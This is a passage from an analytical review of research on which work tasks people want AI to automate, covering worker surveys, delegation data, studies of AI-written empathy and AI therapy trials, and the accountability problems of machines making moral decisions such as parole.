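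Shao and colleagues then looked for what H5 tasks had in common, using ratings of four characteristics: physical action, domain expertise, uncertainty and interpersonal communication. H5 tasks stood out for interpersonal communication in the workers' ratings, and for domain expertise as well in the experts' ratings. This only loosely fits the idea that emotional demand makes people want a human on the task, because interpersonal communication also includes haggling over a price or presenting a budget. The ratings did not cover moral reasoning or accountability separately, so moral demand could not have stood out even if workers cared about it most.

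### Which demands go with exposure to AI

Ranjit and colleagues did ask about moral demand, as well as emotional and novelty demand. They recruited 202 workers on Prolific, who rated tasks they knew well on 33 statements about what the work involves and how it feels. The workers rated 171 tasks, and the team used GPT-4o to extend the ratings to 10,131. The team then compared 3,179 tasks that were exposed to AI, according to the patent index, with 2,349 that were less exposed. All of these were mainly computer work, and the statistical model allowed for differences between sectors and occupations.

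A difference counted only if it was at least 0.1 points on the five-point scale and statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. Seven statements met both criteria. The last column of the table shows whether the pattern also appeared in the human ratings alone.

| What the statement is about | Exposed tasks compared with less exposed tasks (points) | Also found in human ratings alone |
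|---|---|---|
| Novel ideas beyond standard procedures | +0.29 | No |
| Feeling happy and positive | +0.13 | Yes |
| Freedom in how to do the task | +0.11 | Yes |
| Benefit from in-person interaction | −0.23 | Yes |
| Responding to others' emotions | −0.21 | Yes |
| Building relationships | −0.15 | Yes |
| Feeling socially supported | −0.11 | Yes |

Emotionally demanding tasks tended to be less exposed, and tasks that demanded novelty tended to be more exposed. The differences were small, a fifth of a point on a five-point scale across thousands of tasks, so many emotionally demanding tasks will still be exposed.

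The statement about moral reasoning, accountability or subjective judgement is not among the seven, so the difference was either too small or too uncertain to count. Moral demand may still be related to exposure, because the statement combines three things that could affect exposure in opposite ways. For example, inventors might patent many tools for work that calls for subjective judgement, such as design, and few for decisions that somebody has to answer for. A single rating covering all three would then show no clear difference.

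The novelty result has a more serious problem. It was the largest of the seven differences, but the only one that did not appear in the human ratings. Ranjit and colleagues suggest that workers underestimated how novel their tasks were, while GPT-4o's ratings made finer distinctions. This is hard to accept, because the team chose these workers for their knowledge of the tasks and elsewhere treats GPT-4o's ratings as an approximation of human answers, not as the truth. More likely, the 171 tasks were a poor sample for this test. The team picked them partly for high exposure, which would leave few less exposed tasks for comparison. Either way, the finding that AI is moving into creative work depends on GPT-4o's ratings of which tasks are creative.

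Some of GPT-4o's ratings of emotional demand are also strange. Its highest-rated tasks include counselling students about personal problems, as expected, but also performing surgery to prepare a mouth for dental implants and, for court bailiffs, directing visitors to the right office. Oral surgeons deal with frightened patients, but the operation itself is mostly skilled manual work. The model may have rated the whole profession instead of the task. The emotional result deserves more confidence than the novelty result because the workers' own ratings showed the same pattern.

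### Pointless tasks

Workers would also happily give up some tasks for good. The anthropologist David Graeber used the term "bullshit jobs" for work that even the people doing it consider worthless. *Will AI Agents Free Us From Meaningless Work?* (Ghia, Ranjit and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to single tasks. Workers rated five statements, for example that a task feels pointless, that nothing important would change if they stopped doing it, or that they do it only to satisfy bureaucracy. Their answers were consistent enough to combine into one score.

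When that score rose by one standard deviation, automation desire rose by 0.39 points on the five-point scale, and the human involvement workers considered necessary fell by 0.22 points. The rise in automation desire is larger than any difference in the table, although the table measures something else. All the answers about a task came from the same person in one survey, so mood may explain some of the association. Someone fed up with a task may call it pointless, want to be rid of it and say it is easy.

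Ghia and colleagues almost certainly used the same survey data as Ranjit and colleagues. Both papers report 202 workers, 171 tasks, 22 occupations and 12 sectors. Their age and gender figures also match, and they share two authors. Agreement between their results is therefore not independent confirmation.

Opinions of tasks can vary widely within one job. One nurse, for example, found ordering and interpreting diagnostic tests highly purposeful, and recording patients' vital signs less so. Planning a fundraising event was among the least pointless tasks, while processing loan applications and drafting and reviewing legal documents were among the most pointless. Ghia and colleagues stress that a task can feel pointless and still matter, since many tedious procedures exist so that an organisation can comply with the law or account for its actions.

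For the most pointless tasks, workers wanted AI to be fast, simple, practical and strict about rules, and they cared less about whether it could explain its decisions. Someone with many loan applications to process understandably wants speed, but a rejected applicant wants an explanation far more. These surveys include only the people who do the tasks, and the people affected by those tasks can want the opposite from the same software.

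Workers' preferences about AI assistants are less clear across all the tasks combined. Ranjit and colleagues also surveyed 197 AI developers, and report that workers want straightforward systems while developers intend to build polite ones. But the survey statement about politeness included the words "even if that means not being fully honest", so workers may have been rejecting dishonesty rather than politeness. GPT-4o's simulated answers also exaggerated the disagreement, with an average gap between workers and developers of 1.94 points, compared with 1.21 in the real answers on the same 171 tasks. The real answers showed gaps of at least 0.8 points on all twelve traits, so it is hard to single out politeness as the main disagreement.

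### Surveys outside the United States

The International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work, used a Polish survey to estimate which jobs generative AI could affect. In *Generative AI and Jobs*, Gmyrek, Berg and colleagues (2025) collected 52,558 ratings of 2,861 tasks from 1,640 workers, or about 18 ratings per task. The workers rated how far they thought AI could automate each task, so the ratings don't show whether they would like it to. Each worker rated tasks from a broad occupational group, which may have included work they had never done.

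A panel of Polish and international experts then reviewed a large sample of the tasks, and the team adjusted the workers' scores. This makes sense for questions of fact, such as what software can do, because workers may be wrong about the technology. It would make no sense for automation desire, because an expert can't tell a nurse what to want. The Human Agency Scale is harder to classify. Experts may be right to overrule workers if it measures what a task needs, but not if it measures what workers prefer.

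*Automation from the Worker's Perspective* (Armstrong, Chen and colleagues, 2024) instead asked more than 9,000 workers in nine countries how they thought new technology, including robots as well as AI, would affect their safety and comfort, pay, autonomy, prospects and job security. Over half of the workers were in the United States. A team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology designed the survey, and the polling company Ipsos ran it in January 2024 with sponsorship from Amazon. In most countries, more people expected benefits than harm on every count. The exception was the United States, where workers who expected harm to their job security outnumbered those who expected benefits by 5 percentage points. In Poland, those who expected benefits to their job security led by 49 points.

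Workers whose jobs require complex problem-solving or new ideas were more positive. Among office workers with many routine tasks, net optimism about job security was −5% for those who rarely solved complex problems and +25% for those who often did. Problem-solving added 0.21 points to American workers' overall optimism, on a five-point scale, when Armstrong and colleagues accounted for factors such as age, income and education. The figure fell to 0.05 once they also accounted for factors such as job satisfaction, feeling valued by the employer and enthusiasm for new technology. Most of the difference therefore arises because workers who solve complex problems also tend to be happier at work and keener on new technology. The regression had no separate variable for new ideas, so it gives only indirect evidence about jobs that require them.

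These results are compatible with the reluctance of workers in arts, design and media, because people can be optimistic about technology in their jobs and still want to keep the creative part. An illustrator, for example, can expect AI to take over invoicing and file conversion, and look forward to it, but refuse to let it draw.

Armstrong and colleagues also describe an aerospace manufacturer in Ohio that named its new robot so that workers would accept it as a teammate, but they didn't. Some saw it as a threat to the core of their job, while others had noticed that it often stopped and that they could load parts faster themselves. Both groups would have given the same answer to a survey that asked only whether they wanted the robot, but a better robot would have satisfied only the second group.

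### What people delegate in practice

Lee, Cheon and Kim (2026), in *Who Delegates to AI?*, studied what people set AI up to do, which can be compared with what they say they want. They looked at "skill" files on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. A skill file contains written instructions that tell an AI agent how and when to do a particular piece of work. Writing one takes some effort, so it is better evidence of delegation than a single question to a chatbot. After removing files that were unusable, duplicated or unrelated to work, the researchers had about 888,000 left.

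They measured how similar the description of each file is to each of nearly 18,000 O*NET tasks, using a language model that turns texts into numerical vectors. The index for occupation $j$ is

$$AAI_j = \sum_{t} w_{jt} \cdot \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s} \text{sim}(t,s)$$

where $\text{sim}(t,s)$ is the similarity between task $t$ and skill file $s$, $|S|$ is the number of files, and $w_{jt}$ is the task's importance in the occupation. Computer programmers scored highest, at 0.191, and management analysts and technical writers were also near the top. Oral surgeons scored lowest, at 0.041, followed by podiatrists.

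Because the formula averages over all the files, a task that vaguely resembles the typical file on GitHub can score higher than one that thousands of people have delegated in very specific files. The index also matches texts rather than people, so a programmer who publishes a file for drafting contracts raises the score for lawyers, whether or not any lawyer uses it. Lee and colleagues describe the index as an indicator of what early adopters are doing.

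With that caution, AI's capabilities seem to be more closely related to what people delegate to it than to what they want automated. Across occupations, the index had a correlation of 0.56 with a measure of AI capability. Across tasks in the Stanford survey, the desire for automation had a correlation of only 0.17 with the experts' ratings of capability. The two figures come from different measures and aren't strictly comparable, but the contrast is plausible. People may want to be rid of a task that AI does badly, but they won't write instructions for an agent that is going to fail.

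Shao and colleagues found a similar mismatch in early chatbot use. The ten occupations whose workers most wanted automation accounted for only 1.26% of conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude in December 2024 and January 2025. This must be partly because programmers were such heavy users. Investment didn't match workers' wishes either. The team used a language model to match start-ups backed by the investor Y Combinator to tasks, and 41.0% of the matches were with tasks that workers had little desire to automate.

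Shao and colleagues put tasks that workers don't want automated in the "Red Light" zone if experts think AI can do them, and in the "Low Priority" zone if not. They recommend caution with Red Light tasks, not prohibition, because automating them may provoke resistance or harm society more widely. A task's zone depends only on whether AI is judged capable of it and whether the people who do it now want it automated, so a task could be in the "Green Light" zone even if a mistake would ruin a customer.

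The best-paid professionals are the one group whose behaviour might reflect a wish to keep work human. The delegation index rises with pay in occupations that require a bachelor's degree or less, but it falls as pay rises in those that require a master's degree or more, even after Lee and colleagues account for how much current AI tools could help. They suggest that the best-paid professionals may do work that nobody can specify in advance, because it depends on experience and personal contact. Alternatively, these professionals may be choosing not to write instructions they could write, since a profession that writes down its methods makes itself easier to replace. The data can't distinguish between the two explanations, but if the gap persists while AI keeps improving, choice becomes the more likely one.

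### Reasons for caution

Workers have a stake in the answers, and Shao and colleagues acknowledge that some participants may have withheld their honest views because they worried about job security or surveillance. The bias could go either way, since a worker who wants to seem adaptable may exaggerate their enthusiasm. Fear of job loss correlated only weakly with desire for automation, which suggests that the self-interest workers admit to explains only part of their answers.

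Workers' beliefs about AI also reflect the systems available when they took the survey. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) asked experienced workers to grade real AI output on text-based O*NET tasks. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the share of output from leading models that was usable without editing rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to over 70% in the third quarter of 2025. The Stanford survey took place in the middle of that period, and the MIT survey before it. Workers who distrusted AI's accuracy in early 2025 may have been right about the systems of the time, but their distrust is weak evidence about the systems of late 2026.

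Grading real output is also a better test of capability than asking people to imagine an AI doing their job. One lawyer may picture a chatbot that invents court cases while a colleague pictures a tireless junior associate, and their ratings will differ even if they agree about everything else. In the evaluations by Mertens and colleagues, both lawyers would grade the same document. The method works less well for tasks where the relationship is part of the service, because the grader sees only the text.

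The samples leave out many of the workers who matter most for questions about emotional demand. The Stanford survey covered only computer work, which excludes most of what a home health aide or a hairdresser does. Ranjit and colleagues manually restored health and education occupations that GPT-4o had filtered out, but they concede that people on Prolific tend to be comfortable with technology and that low-paid and non-digital work may be underrepresented. Some groups are also very small, since an occupation could enter the Stanford results with only ten participants. The MIT survey has an advantage because the team weighted its answers to represent each country's population.

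People may have different work in mind when they read the same task statement. "Process loan applications" could mean typing figures into a form, checking whether documents are genuine, or deciding who gets the money. A worker who types figures could reasonably call the task pointless and want AI to do all of it, but that doesn't mean a loan officer would consent to automated lending decisions. Ranjit and colleagues reduced the problem by using only tasks that workers knew well, but those workers may still do different versions of the same task.

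### The argument from meaningful work

Ranjit and colleagues argue that the main danger of AI at work is "mass demoralization", a loss of meaning and ownership, rather than mass unemployment. They base this on their finding that workers more often associate happiness, freedom and new ideas with the tasks that are exposed to AI. As AI produces more of the first drafts, people are left to correct them. For example, a product designer who used to explore ideas from scratch might receive finished page layouts and spend the day fixing the cases that the software got wrong. The designer would still have a job and may even produce more, but would no longer do the part that made the job worthwhile.

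The mechanism is believable, but the survey supports it only weakly. Exposed tasks scored 0.13 points higher for happiness and 0.11 for freedom, barely above the threshold for counting, and the result for novel ideas did not appear in the workers' own ratings. The survey also asked whether a task feels "meaningful and worthwhile", but that statement isn't among the seven that passed. Exposure also doesn't measure who ends up with the enjoyable part of a task. A designer who asks AI for ten rough layouts and develops the best one may have more freedom than before.

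The main reply, from Ghia and colleagues, is that if AI takes over the tasks workers find pointless, workers have more time for those they value, and the organisation still gets its forms filled in. Freeing up time for high-value work was also the most common reason for wanting automation in the Stanford survey. On this view, AI could make jobs more meaningful if it takes over the right tasks.

None of the five statements about pointlessness passed the test for a difference in exposure, so there is no sign that AI development is concentrating on the tasks workers would most like to lose. Ranjit and colleagues point out that managers, software vendors and technical teams usually decide what to automate, often under pressure to cut costs. Employers also control the time saved. A lawyer who no longer drafts routine contracts might spend the afternoon advising clients, or might have to review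 twice as many AI-drafted contracts.

The disagreement therefore depends largely on who chooses the tasks and who gets the time saved. Ranjit and colleagues recommend giving workers a say through consultation and collective bargaining, and designing software that lets people mark the stages they want to do themselves. An experiment in the MIT survey gives limited support for this. Some workers read that they could give their employer input on how to use a new technology, and others read that they would get a bonus if it made them more productive. The bonus made people slightly more optimistic about the technology, while the offer of input had no significant effect. Armstrong and colleagues note that reading about a chance to give input is much weaker than having one, and workers who have seen their suggestions ignored may not have believed the offer.

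Even where the argument succeeds, it concerns only the people who do the work. If a radiologist loves reading scans, the hospital has a good reason to think carefully before taking that work away. But the patient, who has never met the radiologist, mainly wants the tumour found, whether by a person or a machine.

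## Emotional work: reading feelings, responding well and caring

A manager who says that a job requires empathy may mean that the worker has to notice when a client is frightened. The client may mean that the worker has to care. AI could satisfy the manager and still disappoint the client, so it helps to separate four things that "requires empathy" can mean:

- **Recognising:** working out what another person feels, and often why.
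- **Responding:** saying or doing something that helps.
- **Feeling:** sharing the other person's emotion, or being concerned for them.
- **Attending:** being present as a person who has chosen to give someone time and attention.

A confidence trickster recognises feelings and responds to them skilfully without caring about the victim. A friend who visits someone in hospital and says the wrong thing has responded badly but has still given the patient their attention.

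*People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026) lists three components of empathy that psychologists distinguish: understanding what someone thinks or feels, sharing the feeling, and being concerned enough to want to relieve it. All three happen within the person who empathises, while responding and attending concern what the other person receives.

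Ranjit and colleagues' survey item for emotional demand covers only recognising and responding to emotions, so a high rating doesn't show that a task needs someone who cares.

### Emotional labour and connective labour

In *The Managed Heart* (1983), the sociologist Arlie Hochschild introduced the term "emotional labour" for managing one's own feelings to produce a display that an employer pays for. Flight attendants had to seem pleased to see every passenger, while debt collectors had to seem stern. Workers could fake the expression, which Hochschild called surface acting, or try to feel the emotion, which she called deep acting. She writes mainly about how workers respond to other people, and treats feeling as a means of producing the display and as a strain on workers who do it all day.

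If the employer wants only the display of emotion, a machine could spare workers that burden. But Christine Rosen, a writer quoted in *Should we outsource emotional labor to robots?* (Rosenberg, 2016), feared that people would get out of practice at being courteous. Diners half know that a tired waiter isn't happy to see them, and both sides keep up the pretence out of courtesy. Nobody needs to do that with a robot that greets everyone identically. Rosen's prediction had no data behind it.

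The sociologist Allison Pugh studied therapists, teachers, chaplains and hairdressers for *The Last Human Job* (2024). She calls their work "connective labour". They attend to another person, form an emotional understanding of them and convey it, so that the person feels seen. A pupil may work harder because a particular teacher has noticed them, and the same praise from a machine would not give the pupil that teacher's attention. A call-centre agent who reads sympathetic phrases from a script does a lot of emotional labour but hardly any connective labour.

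### Early experiments on which jobs suit machines

Waytz and Norton (2014), in *Botsourcing and Outsourcing*, asked 103 people who did small paid jobs online how comfortable they would be with robots taking over their "thinking" tasks and their "feeling" tasks. Average comfort was 3.17 out of 7 for thinking tasks and 2.57 for feeling tasks. Both are below the midpoint of 4, so on average the workers were uncomfortable with either change.

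In another experiment, 54 people read about six jobs, including heart surgeon and accountant. Each job was described to one group as emotional and to the other as analytical. Comfort with robots averaged 4.01 for jobs described as analytical and 3.34 for the same jobs described as emotional. Since a change of wording was enough to move the ratings, they show what people believed about robots at the time rather than what the jobs required. The instructions in the experiment with online workers also said that feeling tasks "require the capacity for feeling", which practically rules out a robot by definition.

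Castelo, Bos and Lehmann (2019), in *Let the Machine Decide*, distinguished objective tasks, which involve measurable facts, from subjective tasks, which depend on opinion or intuition. They ran six experiments with over 56,000 participants. In one, they advertised advice online and counted clicks. For dating advice, 2.1% clicked when the adviser was human and 0.5% when it was an algorithm. For financial advice, the figures were 1.8% and 1.6%.

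Boston University's *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion* (2020) reported that more people clicked on an advertisement for algorithmic dating advice when it claimed that quantifiable data is the best way to choose whom to date. Castelo and colleagues recommended this kind of reframing to marketers, which is a reason to be careful about treating public acceptance as permission to automate.

The distinction between objective and subjective tasks may matter less than it once did. In *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion* (Antoniou, 2025), participants evaluated answers to objective and subjective economic questions and showed no systematic preference for human answers. But this finding may not extend to choosing a partner, which is very different from judging an economist's opinion.

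### Whose words seem kinder

These early experiments asked people to imagine a machine, but since 2023 researchers have been able to show them what one writes. Wenger and colleagues describe a study by Ayers and colleagues (2023) that took medical questions from an internet forum and compared doctors' replies with a chatbot's. Medical professionals who didn't know which was which preferred the chatbot's reply in 78.6% of 585 cases and judged its replies more empathetic. The chatbot wrote much longer replies than the doctors, who may have been short of time.

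Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht (2025), in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, wrote ten short first-person accounts of good and bad experiences. They collected replies from GPT-4, the five best of ten writers, and five trained responders from a Toronto crisis line. Across four experiments, 556 participants read the replies and rated their compassion from 1 to 5.

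The AI replies scored higher than those from both groups. In the comparison with crisis responders, the AI replies averaged 4.08 and the responders' replies 3.47. When participants didn't know who had written each reply, the gap was 0.83 points and they chose the AI reply 74% of the time. When they did know, the gap fell to 0.38 points and the share to 62%. The AI replies did better when responding to bad news than to good news.

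The crisis responders normally help people by telephone, where they can hear the person's voice and leave silences, but here they had to write a single message to a stranger. The raters were also onlookers, and Ovsyannikova and colleagues acknowledge that people in distress might judge the replies differently. The accounts described the experience in words, which made the feelings easier to recognise. The experiment is therefore good evidence that AI can write a compassionate message, but weaker evidence that it can do a crisis responder's job. Repetition could also be a problem. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (2026) describes such replies as following a template, which a client might notice after several weeks even though someone reading a single reply would hardly notice it.

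### What an AI label changes

People value a reply less when they know it comes from AI. In *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025) ran nine studies with 6,282 participants, who described emotional situations of their own. Every reply came from AI, but the researchers told some participants that a person had written it. Those participants found the reply more empathetic and supportive, and felt better after reading it.

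The effect came mainly from replies that stressed shared feeling and care. This fits the four meanings well, because a reader can accept that software has understood a problem, but "my heart aches for you" is false if nobody feels it. Participants who suspected that AI had helped with a "human" reply also valued it less, without prompting from the researchers. Some were willing to wait days or weeks for a person's reply rather than get an immediate one from a chatbot, according to Workplace Insight's *People put a value on human connection*.

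Yin and colleagues (2024) gave people AI or human replies to situations they had described, and labelled each reply, correctly or incorrectly, as AI or human. AI's replies made people feel more heard, but the AI label made them feel less heard. When the labels were accurate, the two effects roughly cancelled out, and people felt about equally heard by AI and humans.

Wenger and colleagues had participants choose whether to get a reply from a human or an AI, then rate the reply they received. In three studies, people read about a situation such as a father's sudden death. In a fourth, 148 people wrote about their own lives and received replies written for them. Participants chose the human 57% to 62% of the time, depending on the study, but rated the AI replies higher in all four. The difference was 0.89 points out of 7 in the first study and 0.26 in the fourth. It was only about 0.2 when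 the human replies were ones that earlier researchers had selected for quality.

A preference of around 60% is real but modest, and about a quarter of the people in the fourth study mostly chose AI. The human on offer was a student assistant or a paid stranger who would write once and never be in touch again, so the experiment provides little evidence about how AI compares with a sister, or with a nurse who has known the patient for a month.

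### Trials of AI therapy

Therapy is a better test than single messages because it lasts for weeks and researchers can measure whether people recover. Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau (2025), in *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, tested a chatbot called Therabot on 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a risk of eating disorders. Among the 106 who used it, symptoms fell by an average of 51% in those with depression, according to Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025). Users also reported trusting it about as much as people trust a human professional. The other 104 adults were on a waiting list, so the trial compared Therabot with no treatment rather than with a therapist.

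Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues (2026), in *Attachment, loneliness, and social support*, did include human treatment. They assigned 977 distressed Israeli students to a conversational AI called Kai, face-to-face group therapy, or a waiting list. After 12 weeks, average anxiety fell from 7.22 to 6.31 on a 21-point scale in the AI group. It rose from 7.47 to 8.65 in group therapy and by almost the same amount on the waiting list. AI clearly did better, but the group therapy did nothing for anxiety. Students could also use Kai at any hour, while the groups met once a week. Individual therapy would have been a harder comparison.

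Other trials found no benefit:

- Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Versus Human-Delivered Online Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Anxiety Symptoms*, gave young adults four weeks of text sessions with a chatbot or with trained students posing as one. Neither group did significantly better than people who got no treatment.
- *Real-World Testing of an Artificial Intelligence Conversational Agent* describes a trial with 76 patients waiting for therapy in London. Depression changed by 2.62 points on average for those given an app called Wysa and by 2.59 for the rest.
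- A chatbot for new and expectant mothers had no effect on anxiety or depression over a full year, according to Yesil (2026), in *AI Chatbots Fail to Lower Maternal Mental Distress*.

Huang and colleagues' trial is unusually informative because it misled every participant who got sessions into believing that the therapist was AI, so knowing that a therapist was human couldn't raise the ratings. Participants still rated the human sessions as more beneficial, and described them as more flexible and supportive. The chatbot ran on GPT-3.5, which was already old when the trial took place in 2024, so a current model might do as well as the humans.

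Newer systems have done better in single sessions. *AI Outscores Human Therapists on CBT in Randomized Trial* (Intelligibberish, 2026) describes a trial with 227 people in which a system from the company Limbic scored higher than licensed therapists at cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches people to question unhelpful thoughts. Limbic designed the trial, and each participant had only one session. *Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions* (Dolan, 2026) describes a separate study in which psychologists scored a chatbot on a scale meant for human therapists. The chatbot did well on empathy but had trouble adapting its techniques to the individual. The theories behind most task scores would predict the opposite pattern.

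Hull, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health*, followed 299 adults who used a company's therapy AI. Average symptoms fell a lot within ten weeks, but 57.2% of the users were in a group that didn't respond. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show how many of the others would have improved anyway. A November 2026 review found a modest overall reduction in depressive symptoms, but Yesil, in *Generative AI Fails to Prove Standalone Therapy Value*, notes that the trials are too weak to show whether the AI was responsible.

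Researchers know even less about harm. Diel and colleagues reviewed 119 papers in August 2026 and listed 22 kinds of mental health harm from chatbots, but how often these occur remains unclear, according to SmarterArticles' *The Unproven Cure* (2026). Trials can miss harm that could occur when someone uses a general chatbot alone, because trial staff are watching. During the Therabot trial, staff stepped in 15 times over suicidal thoughts and corrected the chatbot 13 times when it tried to give medical advice, according to *What 2026 Research Says About AI Mental Health Chatbots*, a software vendor's blog post.

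### Which kinds of empathy AI now has

AI is good at recognising feelings that people put into words, and in some research that Broady and colleagues cite, it read emotional cues better than people did. The results on adapting to individuals suggest it is less reliable at following one person over time or noticing what a client avoids mentioning.

How well AI responds to people's feelings depends on the length of the task. People find single messages written by AI kinder than those written by trained humans. Over weeks of treatment, AI sometimes helps, but there is little evidence that it helps as much as a good therapist.

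None of these experiments could show that AI feels anything. Wenger and colleagues assume that it doesn't, and most of the researchers cited here agree. Participants' ratings can't settle the question, because participants also thought the AI had put more effort into its replies than the humans had, even though a language model exerts nothing like effort when it writes a paragraph.

AI doesn't attend either, in the sense defined above. It answers whoever writes to it and gives up nothing to do so. A better model would not change this, so tasks that require attending will still need a person, but it is hard to say which tasks those are.

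### A nurse with bad news

Suppose a nurse has to tell a family that their father's treatment has failed and he is dying. The hospital has an AI system, and readers in a blind comparison would rate its words as kinder than the nurse's. Should the AI tell the family?

The ratings cover only a small part of the task. The nurse has to see that the daughter has understood and the son hasn't, stop talking when nobody is listening, and stay in the room. The family will also ask factual questions. According to SmarterArticles, sixteen physicians reviewed 888 chatbot answers to medical questions and marked 13.5% of GPT-4o's and 5% of Claude's as unsafe. Newer models may do better, but a gentle tone makes a wrong answer about a last treatment more dangerous because the family is more likely to believe it.

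Even if the AI got every fact right and could read people's reactions through a camera, many families would still feel abandoned by the hospital if nobody who had looked after the dying man came to tell them he was dying. The nurse's presence shows them that his death matters to the people who treated him, and better wording can't replace that. The nurse doesn't need to feel grief for this to work. One who is exhausted at the end of a double shift may feel very little and still do right by the family by sitting down with them.

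The nurse could instead read out the AI's words, but the family might find them less empathetic if they knew the source. In the experiments in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, people rated the same advice as less empathetic when they thought a doctor and AI had written it together than when they thought a doctor had written it alone. The drop was small, but it was as large as when they thought AI had written the advice alone. If the family finds out, the nurse's involvement may therefore do little to make the words seem more empathetic, and hiding the AI's role would mean deceiving people in great distress.

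Using AI to prepare looks more promising. *Human 2.0?*, a 2026 review, describes a randomised trial in which people answering requests for emotional support got AI suggestions as they wrote. They expressed more empathy than those without suggestions, and people who had found giving support hard improved most. A nurse could rehearse the conversation with AI, learn that most families don't understand "we're stopping active management", and then speak to the family herself in clearer words.

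### The argument from the human relationship

The nurse's case illustrates a general argument that part of the value of care lies in the relationship. Anat Perry, a psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem and one of Rubin's co-authors, has argued that empathy matters partly because it takes effort. Someone who listens for an hour could have used that time for something else, so listening shows that the other person is important to them. AI doesn't give up anything to listen, so the same words from an AI don't show that the person is important to it.

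The experiments support part of this. In one of Wenger and colleagues' studies, each extra point of perceived effort raised a human reply's empathy rating by 1.00 points and an AI reply's by only 0.59, so effort counted for more when it came from a person. But because participants thought the AI had tried harder, they often didn't notice the effort people had actually made.

This is a problem for the argument only if the value depends on what recipients believe. *Do you feel like (A)I feel?* (2024), a philosophical reply to Perry, objects that beliefs are a poor foundation because attitudes to AI could change. It adds that a parent's empathy is valuable whether or not the child thinks it is genuine. The example is good, but it also supports Perry, since the parent's empathy is valuable because the parent does care, whatever the child believes. If what matters is whether someone cares, then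 a widow who treasures a year of letters from a friend has lost something if software wrote them, even if she never finds out.

The argument is much stronger for some jobs than for others. It applies to a hospice nurse or a teacher who has known a child for years, but hardly to a flight attendant's smile, which the airline requires and every passenger gets. Much paid care falls in between, and Pugh describes how employers use scripts and checklists that leave workers little room to connect with the people they care for. A hospital that gives its nurses four minutes with each family has weak grounds for objecting that a machine would harm the relationship.

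### People with no one to talk to

The strongest practical objection is that many people get no human care at all. *Comparing Human and AI Therapists in Behavioral Activation for Depression* reports that one in eight people worldwide live with a mental disorder and that there is an acute shortage of people trained to treat them. Even though a therapist would be better, the alternative to AI for someone on a six-month waiting list is usually no care.

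Defenders of human care can reasonably reply that AI has to be better than nothing, and that the trials in London and with new mothers found no sign that it was. But Therabot and Kai did beat a waiting list, so this objection depends on the product, and it will weaken if AI therapy improves. Defenders can also reasonably argue that a cheap substitute makes it easier for a health service never to hire therapists. That is a reason to fund therapists, but a poor one for turning away someone who needs help tonight and would accept it from a machine.

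Some people also prefer a machine because they are ashamed. A man who has gambled away the family's savings may be able to tell a chatbot months before he can tell another person. Ovsyannikova and colleagues cite research in which people disclosed more to machines, perhaps because they didn't fear criticism. In the Israeli trial, 92.4% of the AI users called their conversations supportive and non-judgmental. Anxiety also fell more among students who tended to keep others at a distance.

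Shame often eases when another person learns the secret and doesn't turn away. A chatbot can't offer this, because there was never a risk that it would reject the person. Students in group therapy said that sharing their struggles with others made them feel less isolated and more normal. This suggests using AI as a first step towards telling another person, though it doesn't justify forcing people to tell anyone.

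Whether people take that step is still unclear. The loneliest students in the Israeli trial wrote about 2,490 words a week to the AI, twice as many as the least lonely, and their anxiety fell more. They may have been getting support they couldn't find elsewhere, or putting off looking for it from other people. Hull and colleagues found that loneliness and social contact improved among their users, but they had no comparison group. Shoshani and colleagues had one, but their five outcomes covered symptoms, well-being and life satisfaction, not whether the students had more people to talk to at the end.

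## Moral judgement and responsibility for decisions

Moral judgement, like empathy, covers several things. Ranjit and colleagues measure moral demand with a single item that combines moral reasoning, accountability and subjective judgement. For deciding what AI should do, it is more useful to separate reaching a defensible verdict, understanding the reasons for it, and being the person accountable for it. "Defensible" is a lower standard than "right", because well-informed people can reasonably disagree about a hard case.

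Suppose a man has served eight years of a twelve-year sentence for armed robbery and applies for parole, which would let him serve the rest under supervision outside prison. The parole board must weigh his record, his remorse, his efforts to change, the risk that he will reoffend and what his victims say. An AI system reads the same file and recommends release with a curfew. That recommendation is defensible, because a careful board would have decided the same.

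It is hard to establish whether an AI system understands the reasons for its recommendation about a person, but tests can help. If a man's file records threats against a witness, deleting them should make the recommendation more favourable, while changing his surname should not affect it. A fluent explanation from the system is not enough, because it may have nothing to do with how the system reached its recommendation.

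Suppose the man is released and kills a shopkeeper. The shopkeeper's family can ask the head of the board why the man was free, and the head may have to explain the decision in public, apologise or resign. The AI system can also produce an explanation and an apology, but it has no job or reputation to lose. A better model wouldn't change that, because answering for a decision in this sense depends on what others can demand from whoever made it.

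### Why people object to machines making moral decisions

*People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (Bigman and Gray, 2018) describes a series of online experiments with people in the United States and Canada, including one about parole. Some of its 241 participants read about CompNet, a supercomputer that government agencies use for calculations and decisions. The others read about a state committee of legal experts, mental health experts and community representatives. They rated how acceptable it was for CompNet or the committee to make parole decisions, from 1 to 5. The committee averaged 3.42 and CompNet 1.80.

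Participants also rated the minds of CompNet and the committee. CompNet scored 2.73 for abilities such as thinking and planning, and 1.20 for the capacity to feel things such as fear, guilt or compassion. The committee scored 3.88 and 3.70. In a statistical analysis, these ratings accounted for about 60% of the gap in acceptability, and the ratings for thinking mattered more than those for feeling. But in a similar experiment about a military drone strike that killed children, the ratings for feeling mattered much more, so it isn't clear which part of a mind people consider essential.

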